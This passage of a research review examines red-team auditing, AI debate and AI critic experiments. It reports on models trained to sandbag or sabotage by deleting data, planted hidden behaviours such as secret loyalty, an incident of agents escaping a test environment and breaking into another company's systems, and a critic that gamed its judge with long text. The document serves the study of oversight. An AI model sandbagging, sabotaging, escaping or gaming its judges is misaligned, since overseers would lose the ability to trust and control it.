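Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that American intelligence agencies do not systematically evaluate whether the techniques work. RAND's preliminary review, part of the same project, looked at a limited sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques considered a broader range of possible outcomes, but that doesn't mean their forecasts were more accurate, and better analysts may have been more likely to use the techniques. The RAND researchers suggested testing the techniques in controlled experiments under conditions like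 those in the agencies.

### Planting the fault first

AI researchers can put a known flaw into one model, leave it out of another, and see whether an auditor can tell them apart, which is an experiment intelligence agencies can't run.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether people could detect models that do worse on tests than they are able to. One group trained five models, two of which underperformed in this way. The other three were clean but had odd habits that might mislead an auditor. A second group of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which was which. (Confusingly, the experimenters called the group that hid the flaws the red team.)

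*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five Anthropic models. Researchers had trained three of them to sabotage work at the company, for instance by deleting data, and the other two were clean. None of the models tried to hide anything. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher had two hours to examine the results and classify the models.

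In the other two experiments, an AI model did the auditing without human help. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Of these, 24 had one planted flaw, such as predicting much too low a risk for a group of patients. The auditor could see only the predictions, and it examined each model three times.

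| Experiment | Auditor | Flaws found | Result on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | A team of people | 1 of 2 models | All 3 wrongly flagged |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 models | Both correctly cleared |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent | 35.5% of attempts, or 58% with the best tool | No clean models to audit |
| Liu and Yang | An AI model | 69 of 72 attempts | Problems listed in 21 of 24 attempts |

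Concealment probably explains much of the contrast between the first two rows, although five models per experiment is a very small sample. An auditor who called every model in Taylor's experiment a sandbagger would have been right about two of the five, while the team was right about only one. The team later got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. This exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five correctly, partly because extra training can also improve the scores of a model that isn't sandbagging.

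Treutlein's AI agent would have caught only one saboteur by itself. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but left them out when it summarised thousands of conversations in one report. The researcher found these examples by reading the conversations the agent had scored as most worrying. People who rely on a red team's work therefore have to look at the evidence as well as the summary.

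### What access adds

In an earlier experiment of this kind, Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams tried to discover why a model behaved oddly. Only the three teams that could search its training data found the reason. This might be chance, since only one team lacked access to the data, but the successful teams all relied on finding the same few training documents. The result resembles that of the courtroom experiment by Block and colleagues, in which an opponent did better than a neutral judge only when the opponent had a clue.

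More access to a model isn't always better. The best tools in Sheshadri's experiment sent the model many varied prompts rather than looking inside it. Some of the tools that did look inside produced useful evidence, but the agent ignored or misunderstood it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran simulated audits and found that the value of access depends on the question. Seeing a model's internal workings was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a real answer for a false one. The number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more for measuring whether a model treats two groups differently.

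Outside auditors may get much less access than the ones in these experiments. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

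### Seventeen problems in a clean model

Liu and Yang's auditor missed very few of the planted flaws, but it reported 1,132 problems, and 60% of those that a program could check failed the check. It listed an average of 17 problems on clean models and 10 on flawed ones. The instructions can't fully explain this over-reporting, because they told the auditor to list only real problems and said that the list could be empty.

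About 63% of the failed reports were exaggerations, describing something that was in the model but smaller than the threshold Liu and Yang had set in advance. Only 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find at all. The auditor listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful attempts, so a reader with little time could start at the top of the list. For clean models, however, the program could find no trace of the first item in 11 of the 21 cases.

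False alarms were also common in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), where an AI auditor read answers from a model with no planted quirk. Under two sets of instructions to the model, the auditor concluded only about half the time that the model had no quirk. It rarely did so when the instructions barred the model from denying that it had goals.

In Liu and Yang's study, a program checked nearly every report by querying the model again, which suggests a practical remedy. For the payment code, a red team could submit a test with each finding, and the company could run the tests before a person reads anything. This would remove most invented faults, but it would not help much with a claim like Team B's about Soviet intentions, which nobody could test at the time.

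### When the red team finds nothing

The value of a clean report depends on how often the red team finds a fault when there is one. Suppose again that ten of a hundred code changes are faulty, and that the red team never raises a false alarm. If it finds 36% of the faulty changes, close to the basic rate in Sheshadri's experiment, a change it clears still has almost a 7% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% before the review. If it finds 96%, like Liu and Yang's auditor, the chance falls below 0.5%.

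A company rarely knows which of these red teams it has. Liu and Yang told their auditor which three kinds of flaw to look for, and it found 23 of the 24, missing only the smallest of its kind. A script they wrote specifically for those flaws found all 24. Neither result gives a detection rate for kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant, which are the ones a company most needs a red team to find in ordinary use.

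The prediction is that adversarial AI critics will find faults when they have real access to the system and their audience has to respond to their findings. A report of no faults will be weak evidence that the system is sound unless the critic has already caught similar faults in a blind test. Researchers could test this by planting faults in code changes and separately varying whether the critic can run the code and whether developers must respond to each finding before release. They should count the faults that remain in the released code, because a fault that is reported but ignored can still harm customers, for example by charging them twice.

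## Human judges with two AI debaters or one AI adviser

Researchers use experiments on AI debate to study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They therefore deliberately have the judge answer a question without the evidence that would settle it. Some judges hear two AI advocates and others hear one. A company that receives a red team's report, by contrast, can often test whether the fault is real.

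### Questions about a story the judge hasn't read

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University ran the first experiment in which debate helped judges with a realistic task. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used questions about science fiction stories, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The judges never saw the stories and could almost never guess the answer. The advocates had the full text and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Some sessions were debates, and the others were assigned consultancies, in which a single advocate argued for an answer picked at random. Judges chose when to stop, but each extra round carried a small penalty.

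In the main comparison, the advocates were people standing in for future AI systems that argue better than those of 2023. Most were from the university's debating team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. In about half of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the advocate was defending the wrong answer and the judge had failed to get the advocate to quote the key passage, which an opponent would have had a reason to quote.

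The advantage disappeared when GPT-4, an OpenAI model, replaced the human advocates. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations, and it argued so badly for wrong answers that judges were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). The human debates and consultancies were not strictly comparable, because the team added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the participants changed during those months.

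Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. They had a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, write sixteen versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. In the test phase, 21 human judges worked through 47 questions each, and the researchers collected 953 judgements. Judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with one adviser, and 88% with two debaters. The adviser again defended the wrong answer in half the sessions. People with unlimited time to read the whole story get about 90% of such questions right.

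Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from hearing about the story at all. The second advocate added ten points, the same as in Michael's experiment. Asking questions, which Damaska complained the North Carolina judges never did, made no difference here. Judges who could question the debaters were as accurate as those who only read a finished transcript, perhaps because they could question only the advocates and could not read the story themselves.

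Quotations seem to have mattered more than arguments. When Khan and colleagues used AI judges, accuracy fell if the debaters could argue but not quote, and rose well above its usual level if they could quote but not argue. Arguments gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead, while genuine quotations mostly helped the debater with the right answer. Khan and colleagues therefore expect debate to be useful only where debaters can point to evidence that the judge can trust.

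### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked judges whether 121 factual claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. People have prior opinions about COVID-19, whereas hardly anyone has them about an obscure science fiction story. From 650 survey respondents, they selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, and could cite both reliable and unreliable sources. They collected 448 debate sessions and 448 sessions with one adviser.

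Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects that most people know only vaguely, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. In one question, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into such flights and then gave up. Someone who thinks nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably choose the false one. About half of the participants held a mistaken general belief of this kind. Each participant judged a single question, with copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocates. Of the project's 507 participants, 92 judged an ordinary debate alone and 80 had one adviser.

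Both teams asked for a verdict before and after the session:

| Judges | Help | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Two debaters | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | One adviser | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | Two debaters | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | One adviser | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |
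| Carro and colleagues | Two debaters | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues report that judges' final accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with debate than with one adviser. The difference was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the result for sceptics is not statistically significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because the single adviser made them considerably less accurate, while making sceptics somewhat more accurate.

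The published abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that debate gave human judges an advantage of 4 to 10% across claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The June 2025 full text describes human judges only for the COVID-19 claims and AI judges for the climate claims, so the team presumably added human verdicts on the climate claims later.

The way the team chose its debate judges may have made debate look more effective than it was. All 68 participants first worked with one AI adviser. The team then invited 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore better than the average participant and had already practised.

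Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by using different people for each procedure. Only the debate judges improved significantly, but they happened to start ten points lower, which left them more room to improve. At the end, 53 of the 92 debate judges and 39 of the 80 judges with one adviser were right, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Most of the weaker AI models that judged the same debates gained little accuracy, and a few became less accurate.

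### Who changed their minds

The averages hide two kinds of change. A judge who starts out wrong may correct the mistake, and a judge who starts out right may be talked out of it. The percentages in the two papers are detailed enough to work out how often each happened:

| Judges | Help | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Two debaters | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
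| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | One adviser | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | Two debaters | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | One adviser | 44 of 90 (49%) | 33 of 131 (25%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Two debaters | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

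One adviser corrected people's mistakes about as often as two debaters did. Debate did better because fewer people abandoned a right answer, although among the sceptics in Rahman and colleagues' study the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They also stress that debate protects correct beliefs.

In the North Carolina experiment on bias, a second speaker made a difference only to judges who already expected guilt. This suggests that debate might help people most when they hold a mistaken belief. Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern. With debate, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among participants with a mistaken general belief, and from 62% to 70% among the others. But neither change was significant on its own, and people who start at 20% have more room to improve. In Rahman's study, by contrast, the two groups gained equally.

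The results for confidence were clearer. The single adviser made judges surer of themselves without making them more accurate, an effect that the experiments on fairness had suggested an opponent would have. In Carro's experiment, average confidence with one adviser rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, while accuracy fell slightly. With two debaters, confidence rose from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose as well. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, to measure how well confidence matched accuracy. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, so with one adviser they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

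Judges' confidence after a debate can therefore help identify which verdicts are right. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. Discussion with other judges makes confidence slightly less informative. In one of Carro's experiments, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. The discussion raised their confidence from 66 to 71 but left their accuracy at about 62%. Combining the votes of three people who hadn't consulted each other worked at least as well as discussion.

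### A wrong answer half the time

In all four experiments, the researchers assigned the single adviser an answer to defend, and half of those answers were wrong. The main objection to this research is that no company would use an adviser like that. A good model that chose its own answer would be right far more than half the time, so an adviser with an assigned answer is a weak substitute for an honest one and is easy for debate to outperform.

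The switches in Rahman's experiment support the objection. In 46 of the 52 cases where a mainstream judge gave up the right answer after hearing one adviser, the adviser had been told to argue for the wrong one. An adviser free to give the right answer would have prevented most of these switches.

The same data can be used to estimate roughly how often an adviser would have to be right to match debate. Across all of Rahman's judges, 84% were right after hearing an adviser who defended the truth, 37% after hearing one who defended a falsehood, and 70% after a debate. If those rates held, an adviser would have to be right 70% of the time to match debate. The threshold is higher for Michael's human advocates. Judges were right in about 60% of the sessions with a dishonest adviser and, if half the sessions had an honest one, in about 88% of those. An adviser would then have to be right about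 86% of the time to match the 84% that judges achieved with debate.

These thresholds assume that people would treat a usually reliable adviser the way they treated an unreliable one, which they probably wouldn't. An honest adviser's mistakes may also be harder to spot than a deliberate argument for the wrong side. Still, at Rahman's rates, judges with an adviser that was right 90% of the time would be right about 79% of the time. That is better than with debate, but worse than the 90% they would get by accepting every answer.

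Michael and colleagues reply that they meant consultancy to represent the worst case. Developers train many models on human ratings of their answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that merely sound true. The model may end up arguing persuasively for falsehoods without being told to deceive. Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time deliberately recreates this situation, and it gives the judge the same even odds as a debate. Michael and colleagues concede that a model trained on ratings may be right more than half the time.

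Khan's results with AI judges give the reply some support. When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, judges of debates became more accurate, while judges with one adviser became less accurate. If that pattern continues, a single adviser will become more dangerous as models get better at arguing, at least when it is arguing for the wrong answer.

The reply defends the experiments well as tests of deception, but the design is a bit odd even as a worst case. A judge who knows that an adviser is wrong half the time has good reason to be suspicious. An adviser that answers a thousand ordinary questions correctly and then misleads the judge on the one that matters is more worrying. In assigned consultancy, the adviser is wrong too often to represent normal use, and the judge trusts it too little to represent someone deceived by a usually reliable adviser. The experiments can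 show that an opponent protects a judge from a false case. To learn whether a company should replace its ordinary AI adviser with a debate, researchers would have to compare debate with open consultancy, in which the model picks the answer it defends.

### Twenty minutes of checking

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Confirmation Bias* that they knew of no published test in which any such oversight method beat open consultancy, where the adviser chooses its own answer, with human judges and a leading model as the adviser. Their team, led from Modulo Research, tested two simple methods against open consultancy, and neither gave people a clear advantage. Carro's later experiment again assigned the adviser its answer.

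In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The freelancers first estimated how likely each answer was, then read GPT-4's answer and explanation and revised their estimate. They then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online, without using other AI tools, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; 75% were correct. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

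The people with the list were right 73% of the time and the people without it 74%. After roughly sixteen hours of research each, both groups were about as accurate as the answers they were checking. Specialists reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions would have led a layperson towards the truth.

The research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so they did notice some sign of the error. Many said they had looked for evidence against the AI's answer and, finding none, had become surer of it. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

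Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. An adviser that is usually right does deserve some trust, and a search that finds no problem is weak evidence that there isn't one. But a person who gave every finding its proper weight would, on average, become less sure of a false answer as they learned more, if only slowly, whereas these people became more sure. The average rests on only twelve wrong answers, so a few especially misleading questions could account for part of the increase.

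The experiment can't show how much of the bias came from seeing the AI's answer first, because every participant saw it. A third group that did the same research without the answer would have shown whether people investigate better that way. Schünemann and Bandilla had the same concern about judges who read the police file before a trial. The precaution would be easy to take with AI, since a company can hide a model's answer until the person checking it has written down their own.

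An earlier experiment by the same team came closer to testing the effect of opposing arguments. In it, 192 people each answered four questions and could talk to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half also read a short argument by the model for each of the two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse, while those who also read both arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. Reading both arguments may have kept people from rejecting correct answers, but it didn't make them more accurate than if they had always accepted the model's answer.

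Recchia and colleagues suspect that something similar explains an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the experiment's factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were right less often, and those who exchanged none did best. The successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy raises scores, but it doesn't help people find mistakes by the model that they couldn't already see.

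### The neutral magistrate

The freelancers were, in effect, investigating judges with a file that already contained someone else's conclusion. Michael and colleagues consider whether an AI system that investigates neutrally might do the job better, and reject the idea. They review the usual complaints about adversarial trials, including Frankel's about lawyers' tricks, and think some don't apply to AI. The same model can argue both sides, so neither has the better lawyer, and a long debate costs far less than a long trial. Their objection to the judge-led alternative, a neutral AI magistrate, is that it would have to be rewarded for seeking the truth, "which is precisely the problem we are trying to solve".

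On this argument, a court can appoint a magistrate because it can find people who have no stake in the case and want to get it right. An AI model does what its training rewarded, and people can't directly reward truth they can't recognise. If developers knew how to train a reliably truth-seeking magistrate, they could train every model that way and would have little left to oversee. Debate requires less, because developers only have to train each model to win, and the contest is supposed to bring out the truth.

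This is a strong reason not to let a suspect model, or a copy of it, investigate its own work. If the model that wrote the payment code has learned to hide its mistakes, asking it for a neutral report on the double charge won't help much. But the argument applies only to an investigator that nobody can trust, not to a person or a weaker model that the company has good reason to trust.

The problem of incentives is no worse for a judge who investigates than for one who only listens. Debate already depends on a judge who wants the right answer, because otherwise winning would not show which debater was right. Whoever the company trusts to listen to two debaters could also open the retry function, ask for the bank's log and run a test.

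Debate doesn't solve this problem either. Debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge, so debate depends on Irving's assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Michael and colleagues say they don't know whether this holds for the best possible debaters, and their own debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would work.

A trusted investigator may lack the ability to find the right answer. Recchia's freelancers had no reason to want the wrong answer, yet they were no more accurate than GPT-4. A person checking 4,000 lines of code could easily have the same problem. Limited ability is a better argument for debate than bad incentives, because a debater can take the judge straight to the thirty lines that matter. In Michael's debates, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. An AI assistant that finds passages without arguing for either side might do this as well,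 provided the judge can check those passages and has some way to notice what the assistant leaves out.

Judges in the story experiments weren't allowed to investigate. Michael and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues in which judges could look through the story for ninety seconds, and debate did not make them significantly more accurate. Those debates may have failed because they lasted only one or two turns, but Michael and colleagues also suspect that the judges relied on their own reading and paid little attention to the debaters. If so, much of debate's advantage depends on keeping the evidence from the judge. People with unlimited time to read the story do at least as well as the best debate judges, so debate mainly saves a trusted judge time. Neither Michael nor Khan measured how accurate a judge would be after searching the story for as long as it takes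 to read a debate.

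## AI critics that look for faults in another model's answer

The judges in the story experiments could not read the story. A code reviewer can usually read the whole change, and the hard part is telling whether it works. AI critics suit this situation. One model writes an answer, a second model looks for faults in it, and a judge accepts or rejects the answer. Unlike a debater, the critic does not have to defend a rival answer, so it can report that payment code charges a customer twice without knowing how to write the code correctly.

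The approach assumes that confirming a fault is easier than finding one, which is often true of programs.

### More flaws found, and some invented

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested an early critic at OpenAI. They asked people to list everything wrong with short summaries of stories and articles. People who saw eight criticisms from a model found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

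Readers might simply have accepted bad suggestions from the model, so the team also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Readers found this flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the readers' other criticisms valid when readers had help and 73% when they had none, so the help did not noticeably lower the quality of the criticisms. The models also seemed to detect some flaws that they failed to describe.

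In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic to review programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one. The critic caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. On mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the critic's review to a person's 63% of the time.

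Reviews that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to invent another. Similarly, versions of the critic that caught more real bugs also invented more. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that could adjust this balance by favouring longer or shorter reviews, though they did not know which balance was best. Contractors who edited the critic's reviews caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

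Newer models face the same trade-off. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models checked legal citations, some of which named the right case but pointed to the wrong passage. On these hard examples, the models caught 36.5% to 60.6% of the errors in one collection of documents and 51.5% to 82.7% in another. Instructions that helped the models catch more errors also produced more false alarms, and no model did well on both measures.

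### A critic that is free to agree

The critic in the summary experiment had to criticize even a perfect summary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the solution instead. A strong model solves a problem, and the same model, acting as critic, reads the solution and states whether it agrees and why. The author and critic then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the problem and the whole solution but cannot run code.

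The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems, which could be marked with hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a June write-up of the same project, added more than 700 competition maths problems.

Elasky and colleagues compared the critic with open consultancy, where the model that wrote the solution defends it alone. Their study made a comparison that Recchia and colleagues had found missing from research on oversight, although its judges were AI models rather than people.

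The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognises correct answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. If 60% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.38.

| Task | Author and critic | Judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Answer and critic's first message | Full exchange with critic |
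|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
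| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the May paper, which covered the puzzles and programs, the critic raised the judge's score 7 to 16 points above open consultancy in three of the five pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. With maths included, Elasky and colleagues count five successes in eight pairings. When a commenter asked for plain accuracy, they reported gains of 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in those five successes.

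Open consultancy is a realistic baseline, but comparing against it overstates how useful the critic was in maths, where the author's defence lowered every judge's score. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with the full exchange and 0.682 under consultancy, which counts as a success for the critic, but it scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer. A company that isn't using a consultant should compare the answer alone with the answer and a critique. On that comparison, the critic clearly helped in at most four pairings.

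Where the critic helped with puzzles and programs, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. On programs, the larger Qwen judge wrongly accepted 16.0% of all solutions under consultancy and 8.7% with the critic. It wrongly rejected 3.5% under consultancy and 3.4% with the critic. The critic didn't cause many more false alarms even though it had no opponent, probably because it could agree with the answer. This differs from what the North Carolina results on lone advocates might have led one to expect.

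The commenter also objected that a critic free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". That seems right. The experiment is good evidence that a second opinion from a better checker helps, but not that giving someone a side to argue does.

### Objections to correct work

Elasky and colleagues also recorded how often the critics themselves were right. Their counts give the following rates:

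| Critic | Task | Wrong answers it objected to | Correct answers it objected to | Objections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 78% | 1% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 49% | 3% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programs | 73% | 5% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programs | 47% | 4% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 63% | 16% | 67% |

These critics could have chosen not to object, so their objections are evidence of a fault. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, but the chance of a fault was 85% when its critic objected. The stronger critics' main weakness was missing faults. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with about half of the wrong puzzle answers, often because it accepted the author's rule and checked the answer against that rule instead of against the examples.

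False alarms were more common on programs than on puzzles. A critic that invents a rule for a puzzle has to make it fit several examples, but a false account of what a program does can sound convincing to a judge that can't run the program. In one case, a critic worked through a correct program by hand, left out a subtraction, and concluded that the program printed −1 when it should have printed 3. The author pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the mistake. Running the program would have settled the dispute.

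A critic from a different model family may have different blind spots, but it also has its own misconceptions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) attributes 187 of 1,995 false alarms by such reviewers to what the reviewer had learned in training. In most of these cases, the reviewer wrongly reported that a real tool or feature did not exist. These numbers are approximate because they come from a rough keyword search. The reviewers labeled 70% of the real faults major or critical, but also 55% of the false alarms, so their labels were not much help in telling the two apart.

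Seeing more of the work can also make a reviewer harsher. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers checked work that came with records of how another model had produced it. They caught at least 99% of planted errors on average, whether the record was short or long. But with the longest records, they rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work. Some models, including the Opus models used as controls, did not show this increase.

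Some apparent false alarms are valid complaints that the answer key leaves out. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) reports a check of 100 AI criticisms of scientific papers that matched nothing on a human list of the papers' limitations. Of these, 67 were reasonable criticisms, 20 repeated limitations the papers had already admitted, and 13 were factually wrong. The researchers who built the system sorted the criticisms themselves, so they may have been generous. Even so, a company that counts every objection missing from its answer key as a false alarm will underrate its critic.

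### What the judge does with an objection

Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says.

One programming problem shows how the judge ruled with and without a critic. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given total. The author's program was wrong because it attempted some totals that are impossible. Without a critic, the judge found that the program worked on the examples in the problem statement and accepted it. When a critic was added, it pointed out that the total for three nodes can't be less than 5. The judge confirmed this for itself, wrote a new test that the program failed, and rejected the program.

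The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection very differently. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, but the correct answer was 1. The critic pointed out that input but wrongly gave the program's output as 0. The judge then wrote a table of test results in which the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Another AI model reviewed the transcripts and found the same pattern more widely. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time under consultancy but 31% of the time with a critic present. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less with a critic, while the judges that benefited from the critic kept checking. Nobody compared the reviewing model's labels with a person's, but the difference for gpt-oss is too large to dismiss easily.

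A judge below the capability floor in the June write-up summarises the critic's argument instead of testing it, or makes elementary arithmetic mistakes when it tries to check the argument. The floor depends on the task as well as the model, and there are too few pairings to say exactly where it lies.

The critic's first message helped less when Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model that also served as the critic. On programs, the judge's score from the answer alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but its score with the critic's first message stayed at 0.85, so the critic's advantage fell from about 19 points to 5. Even the original advantage depended partly on the judge's instructions to distrust the author and look for a failing case. Without those instructions, the 35B judge did better on its own, and the full exchange beat consultancy by 7 points instead of 14.

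These results fit the court experiment in which an opponent helped only if it had a clue. The AI critic saw the same problem and solution as the judge, so its greater skill took the place of a clue. When the judge was equally skilled, a critic added only 5 points, which suggests that a second look still helps a little.

The judges may have checked less than the May paper implies. In the successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, a result that simply copying the critic would also produce. In June, Elasky and colleagues wrote that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it identified correctly, fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, because the critic tends to fail on those too.

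If the judge mostly copies the critic's verdict, a company could use that verdict directly and avoid paying for the judge. The judge is worth keeping as protection against a critic trained to win, but the critics in this experiment had no such training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that, in early trials without limits on the message of a critic trained to win, the critic soon dominated by writing at great length, because the judge preferred longer text.

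Letting the author and critic argue for longer usually made little difference. In the three successful pairings on puzzles and programs, the judge gave the same verdict after the full exchange as after the critic's first message between 94% and 99% of the time. The smallest Qwen judge changed its verdict more often. On programs, the later messages led it to accept 104 solutions it would have rejected and to reject 28 it would have accepted, but its score did not improve. Fluet and Lanzi's model suggests that a reply is valuable after an attack by someone who wants to win, but these critics seldom attacked correct answers, so replies had less to correct.

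The critic's first statement therefore matters more than the length of the argument. The most useful objections in the transcripts gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input or a square in a grid, as the studies of devil's advocates had suggested. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds a method on this idea. Two AI advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weak judge can verify, and this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

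### Two wrong solutions, both defended

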